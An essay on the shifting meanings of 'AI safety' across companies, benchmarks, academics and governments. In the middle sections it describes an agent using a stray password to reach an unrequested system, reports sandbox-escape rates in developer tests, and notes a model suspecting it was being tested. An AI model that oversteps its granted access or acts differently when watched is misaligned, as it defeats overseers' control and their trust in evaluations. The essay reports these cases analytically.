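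The raters tended to reward evasive answers, so the models learned to dodge. In *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022, Anthropic replaced the human comparisons for harmlessness with comparisons by a model that consulted a short list of written principles. Under some of these principles, the model judged whether an answer would suit a young child. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-4 in 2023. It used a classifier to check GPT-4's answers against a rubric, and rewarded GPT-4 for refusing forbidden requests and for not refusing innocent ones.

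### Where system cards put the results

Developers report such tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 listed about a dozen topics as "safety challenges", including invented facts, hate speech, privacy, weapons, effects on jobs, and "risky emergent behaviors" such as seeking power. The card used "safety" in roughly the all-harms sense, with content and catastrophe on the same list.

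By 2026 Anthropic was reporting these topics in separate sections. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 begins with evaluations under the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. These cover chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model. A section on cyberattacks follows. "Safeguards and harmlessness" contains later versions of the 2022 tests, and "agentic safety" covers models that act on a computer. Only the last of these four section titles contains the word "safety".

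The harmlessness chapter reads much like a platform's community standards. In one card, Anthropic divides it into harmful requests, child safety, mental health, and "bias and integrity", which includes political even-handedness and elections. A single card can still cover a wide range of topics. In another, Anthropic considers whether a model might undermine decisions within major governments, and nineteen pages later it discusses disordered eating.

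The Opus 5.5 card covers biological weapons in both its RSP tests and its harmlessness tests. The RSP tests measure how much the model could help someone make a weapon, and Anthropic judged that it could help with known weapons but not novel ones. The harmlessness tests measure whether the model would give that help when asked. In longer conversations, it handled biological weapons better than its predecessor, Opus 5, but handled tracking and surveillance worse. Training the model to refuse affects the harmlessness results but leaves its underlying knowledge largely unchanged.

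OpenAI's arrangement is similar. The contents list of its card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) has entries for users under 18, jailbreaks, mental health and hallucinations. "Alignment" is a separate entry, followed by tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, respects warnings and avoids deceiving its users.

### Twelve hazards

Meta's Llama Guard, a model released in 2023 to screen the inputs and outputs of other models, started with six categories of content to filter, including sexual content, illegal weapons and self-harm. Later versions used a list from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the consortium's benchmark for chatbots, which uses twelve categories.

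| Group | Category | Example of a reply that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes | Encourages an assault |
| Physical | Sex-related crimes | Helps someone share intimate images without consent |
| Physical | Child sexual exploitation | Encourages the sexual abuse of a minor |
| Physical | Suicide and self-harm | Encourages disordered eating |
| Physical | Indiscriminate weapons | Helps a user make nerve gas |
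| Nonphysical | Intellectual property | Infringes somebody's rights |
| Nonphysical | Defamation | Makes a false, damaging claim about a living person |
| Nonphysical | Nonviolent crimes | Helps with fraud, vandalism or hacking |
| Nonphysical | Hate | Demeans people for a sensitive personal characteristic |
| Nonphysical | Privacy | Reveals a bank-account number |
| Contextual | Specialized advice | Gives medical, legal, financial or electoral advice without a disclaimer |
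| Contextual | Sexual content | Contains pornography or erotic chat |

The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each category. Each prompt gets one reply, and a panel of language models judges whether that reply breaks the rules. Developers can leave out the sexual content and specialized advice categories if such content is harmless in their product.

All twelve categories fit the content sense of "AI safety", since each describes a kind of text. Only one, indiscriminate weapons, also fits the catastrophic-risk sense, and even that one includes cluster munitions. Hacking is in the same category as arson and money laundering. No category covers loss of control, which a test of one question and one answer could hardly detect.

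The benchmark fits the engineering sense less closely than its "physical" group suggests. Judges of medical advice check for a disclaimer but not for accuracy, so a chatbot could recommend a fatal dose, tell the user to consult a doctor, and pass in that category. Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the things the benchmark does not test. They also exclude bias and environmental impact, which the all-harms sense would include. The benchmark does cover defamation and copyright, probably more because they are familiar legal worries for anyone who publishes other people's words than because of any theory of safety.

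MLCommons has moved away from the word "safety". It called its 2024 draft the "AI Safety Benchmark" and version 1.0 the "AI Risk and Reliability Benchmark", although Ghosh and colleagues still describe the latter as a safety benchmark. A newer draft covers the same hazards but tests for jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into breaking the rules. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists jailbreaks under "security", so the same answer, such as a recipe for nerve gas, counts as a security problem rather than a safety problem if the user has to trick the model to get it.

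### Teams change places

Google linked its responsible AI work to content moderation through a reorganisation in early 2024. Its Responsible Innovation team, which checked internal projects against the company's AI principles, had been part of the office of compliance and integrity, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. The team's founder, Jen Gennai, left, and 90% of the team moved to trust and safety. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that employees doubted whether the company would keep its promise to develop AI responsibly. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form.

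That April, Google's chief executive, Pichai, told staff in *Building for our AI future* that the company had moved several responsibility teams into its central trust-and-safety team, where it was investing more in testing AI. The Responsible AI teams in Google's research division were moving to Google DeepMind to be closer to the people building the models. Pichai expected both moves to make accountability clearer. Google therefore put only some of this work under content moderation. Many people who had reviewed projects for ethical problems now belonged to a department with "safety" in its name, though the new reporting line doesn't establish that their work changed.

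Other companies broke up specialist teams. Meta split up its Responsible AI group in November 2023 and sent most of the members to work on generative AI products. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which it had founded a year earlier to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and spread the remaining staff across other research groups. Superalignment was set up to address catastrophic risks and Meta's group mostly was not, but staff from both ended up closer to product development.

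### Lawsuits and teenage users

On platforms, child protection had largely meant finding sexual images of children and stopping adults from grooming them. AI companies took on the first task. In April 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others signed principles from Thorn, a child-protection charity, on keeping such images out of training data and model outputs.

Lawsuits then drew attention to what chatbots were telling children. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drawn him away from his family. OpenAI denied responsibility. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that November. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle with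 several families.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade in long ones. Ghosh and colleagues had noted that their single-reply test left out some hazards, including those that emerge through extended dialogue.

The companies responded with tools that social networks already used:

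- OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent can link accounts with a teenager, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress.
- In January 2026 OpenAI began to roll out age prediction, which estimates from an account's behaviour whether the user is under 18 and applies stricter rules if so.
- Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025.
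- Meta had put teenagers on Instagram into restricted "teen accounts" in 2024. In January 2026 it suspended their access to its AI characters while it worked on parental controls.

Most of these measures change who may use the model, when, and under which rules, but not the model itself. Legislators were pressing for similar restrictions at the time, so it is hard to tell how much the companies did because of the lawsuits alone.

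Model training changed too. *Protecting the Wellbeing of Our Users* (2025), a post by Anthropic, explains that the company uses reinforcement learning and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, to make Claude respond to talk of suicide with compassion and point people towards professional help. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reported that responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse in some respects. It responded largely by rewriting the system prompt on its own website, a change that doesn't affect people who use the model through another company's app. By September it rated Opus 5.5 about level with Opus 5 on child safety and mental health.

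### A teenager, a pathogen and an agent

Suppose a 15-year-old asks a chatbot how to hurt herself, a man asks it how to make a pathogen more infectious, and a programmer asks it to repair some software. During the repair, the model finds a password in a stray file and uses it to enter a system that nobody asked it to access.

The company can train for the first two cases in much the same way. It writes a policy, collects prompts like these, has people or models score the replies, and adjusts the model towards the better ones. The model should refuse the man's request. A flat refusal might leave the girl feeling worse, so a good answer to her would withhold the methods, take her distress seriously and tell her where to find help. In both cases, the conversation itself contains nearly everything a judge needs to score the reply.

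Classifiers can add another layer of protection. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that those on Claude Fable 5.2 block most biology research tasks and pass the request to an older model. Such filters also stop legitimate scientists, who can apply for access to a less restricted version. Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks than with the previous Fable and said the safeguards were as robust as before.

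Neither method would catch the agent. The programmer's request was innocent, so there was nothing to refuse, and the model's final message might be a polite and accurate account of the repair. To find the problem, somebody has to look at what the model did along the way. Anthropic tested this in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment for running software). Most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

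The fall suggests that developers can reduce this behaviour, and reinforcement learning may well be part of how they do it. But they need different material: tasks that give the model a chance to overstep, and a record of its actions. The low figure should also be treated with some caution, because Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested. Help Net Security reports that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

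Even a chapter on agents may be mostly about refusals. The "agentic safety" chapter in the Anthropic card whose divisions are described above opens with people who use agents maliciously, for hacking or influence campaigns. These cases are like the pathogen case, except that they involve actions instead of text. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi lists a different kind of test from Anthropic's November card, on a model's "propensity to publish harmful content to public package registries", the shared libraries from which programmers download code. There, "harmful content" means something an agent releases into the world rather than an offensive reply.

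The girl's case and the man's case are therefore both called safety partly because companies handle them the same way. A company could use the same policy team, raters and classifiers for self-harm and bioweapons, and it was convenient to call all of it safety. The agent's case got the label for a different reason, the older worry about machines that escape control.

### "Safety theater"

In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, a contributor to the forum LessWrong objected to calling both content filtering and extinction prevention "AI safety". The post argued that companies block outputs mainly to protect themselves from liability, and that filters hide a model's bad tendencies without removing them. It also argued that people annoyed by the filters would dismiss everyone who worked on "AI safety", including those trying to prevent extinction. One of its examples was OpenAI's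 ban on photorealistic faces in its image generator, DALL-E. The contributor wanted companies to admit when they blocked outputs because of liability, and wanted researchers to use separate terms for reducing bias and reducing existential risk.

The evidence for reputational damage was a handful of Twitter posts, and commenters doubted that these represented public opinion. One asked who would understand both kinds of work, dislike the filters, sympathise with the effort to prevent catastrophe, and still confuse the two. Someone who attended a March 2024 meeting of a White House advisory committee later told Albergotti of a related fear, that "AI safety" might become synonymous with what conservatives call "woke AI". This is one unnamed source's worry about what other people will think, but the source was close to policy.

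Other commenters looked for a better word. One had recently learned that platforms used "safety" for matters such as pornography and racism, and thought the word had ended up with two meanings by accident. Another proposed "security", which sounded more prestigious and had a body of research that might be more useful against existential risk.

One commenter compared AI to a boat, where security keeps people from stealing it and safety keeps them from falling off. The commenter thought alignment was more like safety, because its purpose is to avoid creating an adversary, and it may be too late once a superintelligent one exists. Someone replied that "the boat is thinking", meaning that advanced AI comes with an adversary built in.

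The term "security" fits the case of the man with the pathogen. If AI systems can think, it also fits the case of the agent that used a stray password. It doesn't fit the case of the 15-year-old, who isn't attacking anything and whom no one is attacking.

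## The dispute over a broad or a narrow meaning

Some of the LessWrong commenters wanted a new word for preventing catastrophe, because companies were already using "safety" for work on pornography and racism. Two philosophers, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), have since argued in *What Is AI Safety?* for keeping the old word and defining it broadly. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They call this the Safety Conception, which matches the all-harms sense of the term.

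### The argument for covering all harms

The argument begins with the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's manifest concept, which its members believe they are using, and its operative concept, which determines how they actually apply a word. For example, a school may define lateness as arriving after nine, while its teachers mark pupils late only after a quarter past.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini see a similar mismatch among AI safety researchers. Wikipedia's article on AI safety defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI, which is close to the Safety Conception. The article then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks. The AI Alignment Forum, a website for researchers, gives the danger to civilisation as its main reason for existing. People often treat research on bias, misinformation and privacy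 as marginal to safety or as a different subject. Most of this evidence comes from introductions and mission statements, so it is better evidence of how people describe the field than of how they classify particular papers.

Researchers could resolve the mismatch by changing either what they say or what they do, so it doesn't settle which concept to keep. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore ask what a concept of AI safety is for. They say it should explain why the field's central research programmes belong together and help to reduce the harms that AI causes. They accept that a definition can reduce harm only indirectly, by influencing which projects get priority and which experts policymakers consult.

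For the first purpose, they point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Interpretability, the study of how a model computes its answers, uses the same methods whether the worry is racism or a coup. A language model's hate speech and its bomb instructions also both come from the text it learned from. A definition that covered only future catastrophes would include some of this research and exclude the rest, while one that covered only safety engineering would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power. Any definition broader than the Safety Conception would include projects that have nothing to do with harm.

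The point about hate speech and bombs fits the girl who asks a chatbot how to hurt herself and the man with the pathogen, because companies handle both kinds of request with the same raters and classifiers. It fits the agent with the stray password less well, because developers had to build different tests to catch that behavior. The three cases share an aim, but that doesn't make them a single discipline, just as cardiology and road engineering are separate disciplines even though both prevent deaths.

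For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. One ranks projects by how much harm of any kind they are likely to prevent, and policymakers consult whoever knows most about preventing it. Another counts only future catastrophes. The third accepts only engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the first community to prevent the most harm, because the others rule out some good projects in advance. They also worry about gatekeeping. If two teams ran similar experiments on a current model, a community concerned with future catastrophes would recognise only the team that claimed its results would apply to future systems.

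An obvious worry is that work on catastrophes would get less attention. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority, and that a community that ranks projects on their merits would still put it first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives. They suspect that it would not rank first.

Even this broad conception leaves out questions that are mostly not about reducing harm, such as who may legitimately hold power over AI, how to achieve justice for people it has already harmed, and how to make it improve people's lives. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini still make large practical demands. They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders to be open to safety research that doesn't mention catastrophe.

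### Sociotechnical safety

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson had already argued that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means studying an AI system as part of the social system around it. For instance, a diagnostic model that is accurate in the laboratory might still endanger patients in a hospital where nobody has time to check its output for mistakes. Lazar and Nelson also noted that big AI companies were cutting the trust-and-safety teams that dealt with present harms while purportedly investing heavily in AI safety.

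Lazar and Nelson's argument is mainly about methods, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini's is about which harms count. Someone who cared only about extinction could agree with Lazar and Nelson, since a company in a hurry might ignore its own engineers' warnings. In practice, the two kinds of breadth tend to go together. *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), a reading list from the American research institute Data & Society, includes advice from the committee that advises the White House on AI, which wanted the US AI Safety Institute to treat safety as an "expansive field" that included both model engineering and broader societal concerns.

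By then, governments had put a broad meaning of "safety" into a diplomatic text, the declaration of Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), the philosopher Tasioulas said that the declaration stretched the term beyond catastrophe and threats to life to include human rights and the United Nations' development goals, or "pretty much all values under the sun". He hoped this meant that governments had recognised the existential-risk framing as too restrictive, but he also wondered whether they had simply wanted a politically neutral word that different factions could gather under.

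On the same page his colleague Brent Mittelstadt complained that the summit had defined safety too narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism. Both could be right, because Tasioulas was describing the declaration and Mittelstadt the choice of topics. In Harding and Kirk-Giannini's terms, the governments' manifest concept was broad and their operative concept was narrow. But the opening of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is more ambiguous than Tasioulas's remark suggests. It calls for AI that is "safe" and welcomes cooperation on sustainable development and human rights in a separate sentence, so a reader could take these as parts of safety or as additions to it.

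### Separate names for separate problems

Yudkowsky argued publicly for a narrower term in March 2024, when Albergotti asked several people about the expanding definition of "AI safety." He wanted different names for stopping AI from killing everyone and for making banks' AI grant loans fairly. "It is usually wiser to think about different problems differently," he said. The two problems differ in how people can learn about them. An auditor can compare a bank's refusals across groups of applicants, correct the model, and check again the next year, but nobody could correct a model after human extinction.

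Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an organisation long concerned with existential risk, preferred that people name their specific concern, such as "deepfakes". This is good advice for someone writing a paper, but it doesn't help an institution that works on several concerns and needs a name.

Albergotti drew a comparison with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects American workers from physical harm. He asked readers to imagine that OSHA also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers, make sure that firms' products were safe, and reduce carbon emissions. He argued that no agency could do all of that, and that the people trying to stop criminals from making bioweapons should not also be responsible for ethnic diversity in generated images.

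Albergotti's comparison supports a division of labour, which is compatible with a shared name. OSHA is part of the Department of Labor, which also runs job-training programmes, and nobody expects OSHA's workplace inspectors to teach the courses. Ciaran Martin, a professor of public management who also commented on the summit for the University of Oxford, took roughly this view. He grouped disinformation, biased public services, cyberattacks and biochemical weapons together as "security and safety challenges", but said they all needed different solutions. The comparison is a better objection to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's demand that companies stop having separate ethics and safety teams.

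Nelson replied that some people were trying to make a broad term narrower. She thought Britain's institute had tried to confine safety to technical questions about future systems. The American approach, as Vice President Kamala Harris had described it, included young people's mental health, fraud against older people, and the surveillance of workers. The historical evidence for Nelson's claim that the term had always been broad is weak, especially the evidence that it covered injustice. But she also said that these issues had some support in both parties, which partly answers the fear that a wider definition would make safety a partisan cause.

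Yudkowsky also said that most people in the field of AI bias had been very scornful of extinction risk. He guessed that they wanted to broaden every term for the effort to prevent extinction in order to kill that effort. He acknowledged that this was conjecture, and the article contains no evidence for it. People who sincerely believe that present harms deserve more attention would say the same things. At least one advocate of the broad term also doesn't fit the description, since Kirk-Giannini has co-written a survey of the arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe.

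### Keeping the engineers' meaning

Others think the argument over which harms to include overlooks the standards that the word "safety" implies. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) want "safety" to mean what it means in nuclear power and aviation. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of borrowing the terms of safety engineering without meeting its standards, which they call "safety revisionism".

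Engineers need a threshold, a level of risk above which somebody has to act. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought experts should estimate the risks, but that in a democracy others should decide how much risk to accept. Once a threshold exists, engineers can write a safety case to show that a particular system meets it in a particular setting. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework reverses this order by using a safety case to set the target. They also criticise developers for claiming that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a number.

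The same system can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no test for vehicles in general. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that, for the same reason, a model's scores on general tests can't show that an army can safely use it to choose targets.

Khlaaf and Myers West think the looser meaning has made safety easier to dismiss. In February 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and called for building things such as reliable power plants. They answer that safety engineering is what makes power plants reliable. This is a good reply to Vance, but it doesn't show that he would have spoken differently if AI researchers had kept to the engineers' definition, since politicians also complain about safety rules in industries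 where the word has a precise meaning.

Khlaaf and Myers West also regard fears about autonomous AI as speculative. That view was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now, because Anthropic has since measured the rate of at least one such hazard, its models breaking out of a weakened sandbox. Khlaaf and Myers West could still object that the rate comes from artificial scenarios and that no public body has decided what rate is acceptable.

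Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also place AI safety within the wider tradition of technological safety, but they do so because they want more kinds of researchers to join the discussion. They say they don't mean to diminish the importance of engaging with existential risk.

### Safe applications

Andrew Ng (2025), an AI researcher and entrepreneur, would give up the term "AI safety" altogether in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*. He compares it to "laptop safety", which he considers an obviously flawed idea because a laptop's safety depends only on how someone uses it. He contrasts AI and laptops with an unsafe aircraft, which has a large chance of a mishap even with a skilled and attentive pilot. He prefers "responsible AI" because it puts the responsibility on the people who build and use applications.

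The laptop comparison works for non-consensual deepfake pornography, one of Ng's examples, because the user brings the harmful purpose. It doesn't work for the agent that used a stray password while repairing software, because the programmer asked for something harmless and the model's training produced the intrusion. By Ng's test, the programmer is like a careful pilot and the model is more like the bad aircraft. Laptops are occasionally unsafe in this way too, and manufacturers have recalled some because the batteries caught fire.

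### Refusing the shared banner

Brian Chen, policy director of Data & Society, advised critics of the AI industry to resist a broad definition of AI safety, even though it gives their concerns a place in government policy. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) responded to a speech in which Harris asked governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". Chen agreed that AI should be safe and that the speech was smart politics. But he feared that officials would answer every complaint with standards, audits and reporting requirements, and leave alone the surveillance and the weak position of workers that, in his view, make AI profitable.

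Chen's precedent was the Truman administration's promise of a "right to safety" for Black Americans who faced white mobs. He follows the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, who argues that the administration made state violence look legitimate by defining safety as freedom from "lawless violence". Reformers then modernised the police, and prisons grew. This is a single historical analogy from a very different field, and Chen says only that "AI safety" may have a similar effect.

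Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede part of Chen's point without discussing it. They say that questions of power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, so even their broad conception would leave out much of what Chen cares about. His advice has been hard to follow, though. Eight months later, his own organisation published its reading list on how to advance AI safety, which included a policy brief he had co-written.

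### Whether people would weigh harms on their merits

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's first imaginary community does so well because they give it good judgment as well as a broad definition. Real people could adopt the broad definition and still choose projects according to fashion or political pressure. They could also keep two separately named fields and let funders compare them fairly. Patients with eczema are no worse off because a hospital's cardiologists don't treat it, as long as the hospital also has a dermatologist.

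The comparison between the three communities misses this because it counts only the harm that the AI safety community prevents. The comparison is more convincing about access to policymakers. A government that calls a meeting on "AI safety" may not invite experts who aren't associated with that phrase. Mittelstadt complained, roughly, that the British summit had excluded a decade of research in this way.

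People also disagree about what merit is. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, criticise the practice of ranking risks by expected value, which means multiplying the size of a loss by its probability. Suppose a project reduces the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, its expected benefit is

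$$8 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{-6} = 8{,}000 \text{ lives}$$

If a trillion future people count as well, the benefit rises to about a million lives, and almost no project on biased lending could match that. Loi and colleagues object that this calculation cannot account for rights, which a benefit to other people cannot simply outweigh. They say that work on near-term harms and work on long-term harms could in theory inform each other, but not while one framework is "designed to override the other".

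This is a strong objection to arguments that depend on huge future populations. It is weaker against somebody who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone now alive. That is an expected loss of 800 million lives, even without counting future generations, so the dispute would mainly be over whether 10% is a sensible estimate. A shared definition wouldn't settle the ranking either way. Yudkowsky could accept the Safety Conception and still put extinction first, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini put it lower, because both sides could claim to be judging the risks on their merits.

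A broad term can also hide differences in how serious harms are. Anthropic's early reward model rated insults and bomb instructions on a single scale of harmlessness, and the MLCommons benchmark uses as many prompts for missing disclaimers as for weapons such as nerve gas. But Anthropic's later system cards cover at least as many harms and report them in separate chapters with different tests. The breadth of the term seems to matter less here than whether somebody combines the results.

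### Whether the two communities work together

The call for integration assumes that researchers on social harms and researchers on catastrophic harms now mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested this by looking at who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

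Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its matched keywords that were safety keywords. About 45% of the papers scored 1 (pure safety), 46% scored 0 (pure ethics), and 9.5% scored in between (mixed). They scored authors the same way and drew a network of the 4,564 who had at least two papers, linking those who had written together.

Their headline result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors on the same side. For safety researchers alone the figure was 73.5%, and for ethics researchers 68.2%. All three were higher than in randomised versions of the network. However, 51% of the authors in this network were mixed, and they seem to be missing from the calculation. If there are $s$ links within safety, $e$ within ethics and $c$ between the two, the separate figures give $s = 2.77c$ and $e = 2.14c$, so the overall share is

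$$\frac{s+e}{s+e+c} = \frac{4.91}{5.91} \approx 83.1\%$$

This matches the published figure exactly and leaves no links for any other authors. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have either omitted the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. The 83.1% is good evidence that specialists tend to work with others on the same side, but half of the researchers who publish repeatedly in these areas have used both vocabularies.

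The keywords create another difficulty. "Interpretability", "testing" and "validation" count towards safety, while "hate speech", "misinformation" and "transparency" count towards ethics. This method would therefore class testing chatbots for hate speech as mixed, although teams doing that work at most AI companies would call it safety. The labels also don't separate people worried about extinction from people who study ordinary robustness.

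Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps of co-authorship separate two people. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. Pairs of ethics researchers were connected even less often, at 15.0%, while the figure for pairs of safety researchers was 23.6%. By seven steps, the gap between the communities was no longer statistically significant.

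Roytburg and Miller describe the connections between the fields as fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. The figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration comes from the ordinary shape of the network, in which a few people have far more co-authors than the rest. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the top 1%'s share fell to zero, but it also fell to zero in both randomised networks.

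Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship also misses people who read and use each other's work without writing together. The study can't establish whether the names keep the groups apart, because lawyers and machine-learning engineers would probably publish in different places whatever they called their subject.

Some researchers have tried to bring AI safety and AI ethics together under one name. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a two-day meeting in November 2023, co-organised by Lazar, where AI safety researchers talked with researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI goes further by putting both words in its name. Roytburg and Miller praise it for this, but note that its call for papers still tends to sort safety and ethics into separate tracks.

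## How governments moved from "AI safety" to "AI security"

Governments that wanted to test AI models had to name an institute and tell it which harms to look for. Britain and the United States both chose the word "safety" for their institutes' names in November 2023, and both had dropped it by the middle of 2025.

### What "safety" covered in 2023

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Delegates from 28 nations, including the United States and China, agreed to work together on risks that could be "catastrophic" (Chan and Lawless, 2023). The summit dealt with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. According to the AI Safety Institute, a discussion paper published by the British government before the summit divided the risks of these models into misuse, societal impacts and autonomous systems. Of these three, only misuse necessarily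 involves someone who intends harm.

AISI began work at the same time. It grew out of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, whose head, Ian Hogarth, became its chair. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government described its mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it would explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all". UKAuthority's *UK Government launches AI Safety Institute* describes the most extreme risk as humans losing control of AI.

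This remit covered many kinds of harm, but AISI was to test only new frontier models. A bank's lending software would have fallen outside its work, however unfairly the software treated applicants. People who later argued about whether the institute had "dropped bias" often overlooked this limit.

Vice President Kamala Harris offered a definition without any such limit in a speech in London on the summit's first day. A White House note to reporters listed "Defining AI Safety" among the speech's goals (American Presidency Project, 2023). *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) describes a senior who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father who goes to prison because of biased facial recognition. Harris asked whether each case was not "existential"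 for the person or family.

Harris took "existential", a word that researchers used for the end of humanity, and applied it to one person's life. The result resembles vertical concept creep, though it happened in a single speech rather than gradually. Two of her three cases were mistakes by fairly ordinary software and involved no attacker or frontier model. Neither government's institute ended up responsible for that kind of case.

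The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. President Biden had just signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, so official American usage already included both "safe" and "secure". The order covered systems that could pose risks to national security, the economy, and public health or safety, according to *US Vice President Harris to call for action on threats from AI* (2023), a Reuters report. The new institute was to share information and collaborate on research with counterparts abroad, including AISI.

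The American institute's testing was much narrower than Harris's definition of AI safety. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, which it hoped would advance "safe and trustworthy" innovation. Later that year, the American and British institutes jointly tested models from both companies before release. They looked mainly at biology, cyberattacks, and the models' skill at software and AI development. In Harding and Kirk-Giannini's terms, the American manifest concept of AI safety covered all harms, but the operative concept was already close to national security.

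### How "safety" became a partisan word

In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers and American founding fathers. Google apologised and stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people while it worked on a fix.

Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, published that June, explains how this could happen. A model trained on the internet reproduces the internet's prejudices, so an image generator might draw only white people when a user asks for professionals. Retraining the model would take months and a lot of money, so companies added "guardrails", which are partial fixes on top of the trained model. If the correction is too strong, it also applies where it makes no sense and produces, for example, an all-Black portrait of the founding fathers.

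Many conservatives saw this as proof that technology companies had built "woke" politics into their products and called it safety, though an engineer might see a badly tuned correction. Axios credits Elon Musk with leading an effort to make "AI safety" mean the removal of guardrails on what a model may say. He told an audience in May 2024 that AI "should not be taught to lie". A company could therefore claim to be pursuing AI safety whether it filtered racist output or refused to.

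The complaint was about "AI safety" in the sense of controlling what AI systems produce. Researchers who studied biological weapons or AI systems escaping human control were not responsible for the founding-fathers pictures, but they also called their work "AI safety", and at least one person close to White House policy had worried that conservatives would lump the two kinds of work together.

Critics also complained that safety rules would slow down the industry. Vice President JD Vance made both this complaint and the one about ideological bias at the Paris summit in February 2025, where he promised to keep American AI free of such bias. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reports that he also said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, the subject named in an earlier summit's title. The summits had dropped "safety" from their titles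 before Vance spoke. South Korea hosted the "AI Seoul Summit" in 2024, and France called the Paris meeting the "AI Action Summit", so American conservatives weren't the only people moving away from the word.

The Gemini pictures came up again in July 2025, when President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order mentioned a model that had changed the race or sex of the founding fathers. Both institutes already had their new names by then.

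### Britain chooses "security"

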